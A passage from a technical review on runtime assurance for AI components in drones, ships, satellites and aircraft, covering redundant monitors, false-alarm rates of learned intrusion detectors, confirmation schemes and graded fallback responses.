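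*GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. For a vehicle, this works best when the second source measures something physically different, as squat switches would have done on Amazon's newer drone, which lacked them.

Cofer's taxiing system follows this principle with three conventional monitors, based on GPS, computer vision and motion sensors. However, the monitors are not fully independent. The vision monitor can correct the GPS monitor's position, and the motion-sensor monitor starts from the better of the other two monitors' estimates, so a wrong position could spread from one to the next. The vision monitor also needs a clear view of the centreline, so glare could disable both it and the neural network.

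### When the protection is AI

So far the AI has been the component under supervision, but in the cases that Illiashenko and colleagues describe, AI protects the system by detecting cyberattacks. They acknowledge that this protection reduces the risk of dangerous failures without eliminating it, and that it can itself fail dangerously. Their SISMECA tables start from attacks, but two of their three cases, a drone and a ship, can also illustrate hazards that start from a failure of the protective AI.

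A company uses drones for surveillance. An attacker jams a drone's radio link, which makes the drone switch to autopilot, and then transmits false GPS signals to lure it to a landing place the attacker has chosen. The drone's normal return-home function does not work without the link, so the developer adds a learned intrusion detector and a second component, trained by reinforcement learning, that finds a route home.

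The drone is no worse off if the detector misses an attack than if it had no detector, but a false alarm may make it stop using a correct GPS position and follow a learned route instead. That route could lead past a new crane or use up the battery. Two learned components act in sequence, and neither is the simple, verified backup that runtime assurance requires. ECSS's advice not to back up machine learning with more machine learning applies well here.

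The detector also gives an attacker a new target. Someone who just wants to bring the drone down may only need to send a signal that reliably sets off the alarm, rather than one that fakes a convincing position.

A shore control centre steers an autonomous ship, and a neural network searches the centre's data traffic for intruders. The network's developer trains it on either NSL-KDD or CICIDS, two general public data sets with examples of normal computer traffic and various attacks. NSL-KDD is an improved version of a data set from a 1999 competition. Neither data set was recorded at a ship control centre.

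This creates a dataset shift before the system goes into service. The detector may flag traffic that is normal for a ship, especially in an emergency, when an operator sends many rudder and engine orders in a few seconds. False alarms would then be most likely when the operator most needs control. Illiashenko and colleagues warn that an attack that makes the system unavailable would leave the ship without control and invisible to the centre. If an alarm automatically blocks the operator's connection, a false alarm has the same effect without an attack.

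### How rare is a rare false alarm?

A detector that makes 10 checks a second and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 checks would give a false alarm about every 2.8 hours, because 100,000 checks take 10,000 seconds.

At this rate, about 6% of ten-minute drone flights would have a false alarm. If every alarm triggers an immediate landing, a fleet that makes 6,000 such flights a day would have about 350 forced landings a day. Some of these drones, which had nothing wrong with them before the alarm, would come down on roads or among people.

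A ship would get eight or nine false alarms a day. If it stops for each one, it loses hours in open water, but in a narrow channel it can drift aground or into the path of another ship. A satellite would get more than 3,000 false alarms a year. If each one triggered safe mode and the ground team needed a day to restore normal work, the satellite would hardly ever operate normally. Entering safe mode while approaching another spacecraft could also cause a collision.

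Developers can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks. In a simplified example, the detector gives each check a score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in normal operation and on 5 during an attack.

| False-alarm rate per check | Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms | Share of attack checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 100 seconds | 3% |
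| 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 | 2.8 hours | 23% |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.2 | 12 days | 58% |

Guérin and colleagues describe a monitor's false alarms as a loss of availability and its missed errors as a loss of safety. That distinction holds for a machine that can stop safely, but for an aircraft in flight, false alarms can reduce safety too. The best alarm threshold therefore depends partly on how dangerous the fallback is.

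Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. With one attack in 1,000 flight hours, the middle setting gives about 360 false alarms for every attack. Operators who get used to false alarms may dismiss a real alarm.

### Making an alarm less dangerous

Developers can partly avoid this trade-off by requiring confirmation. Suppose the detector uses the sensitive threshold in the top row but acts only after three consecutive alarms. If normal scores vary independently from check to check, a false alarm would occur about once in three years. The detector would still catch an attack within its first three checks 92% of the time, compared with 77% for a single check at the middle setting. Confirmation adds a fifth of a second of delay, which counts towards t_d in the switching condition.

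Real alarms are seldom independent, however. A GPS signal reflected between tall buildings can last for many seconds and trigger all three. Păsăreanu and colleagues include confirmation in their model of TaxiNet. A check on the network rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images, or 18%. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts only after a set number of rejections in a row. If the images were independent, a system that took five a second and aborted after five straight rejections would still abort about three times an hour. In fog it might abort almost at once, though stopping may well be right then.

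A *graded response* limits the damage from alarms that get through. Cofer's taxiing system has three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. If the danger passes, the aircraft speeds up again, which avoids a needless stop on a runway. In the earlier margin table, halving the speed cut the required margin from 5.5 to 2.0 metres, so a mild response can be enough if it comes early.

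Other vehicles could respond in a similar way. A drone that detects a possible GPS fault could first check its GPS position against data from its camera and motion sensors. A ship could reduce speed and ask the operator to confirm an order over a second channel before cutting the connection. A satellite could postpone engine firings while keeping its solar panels pointed at the Sun. None of these steps is always safe. For example, slowing down can be dangerous for a ship that needs speed to steer in a strong current.

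Engineers therefore have to analyse the fallback as carefully as the AI component. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) jointly analyses a neural-network autopilot for formation flight and the runtime-assurance system that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. Two protective functions can each be correct and still conflict, for example if the only turn that avoids another aircraft leads out of the permitted area.

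Guardrails handles several limits by using the smallest remaining margin, and its single backup manoeuvre must satisfy them all. Its flight tests did not include other aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work. Collision avoidance would require a different backup manoeuvre, because a level turn away from a boundary could take the jet straight towards another aircraft.
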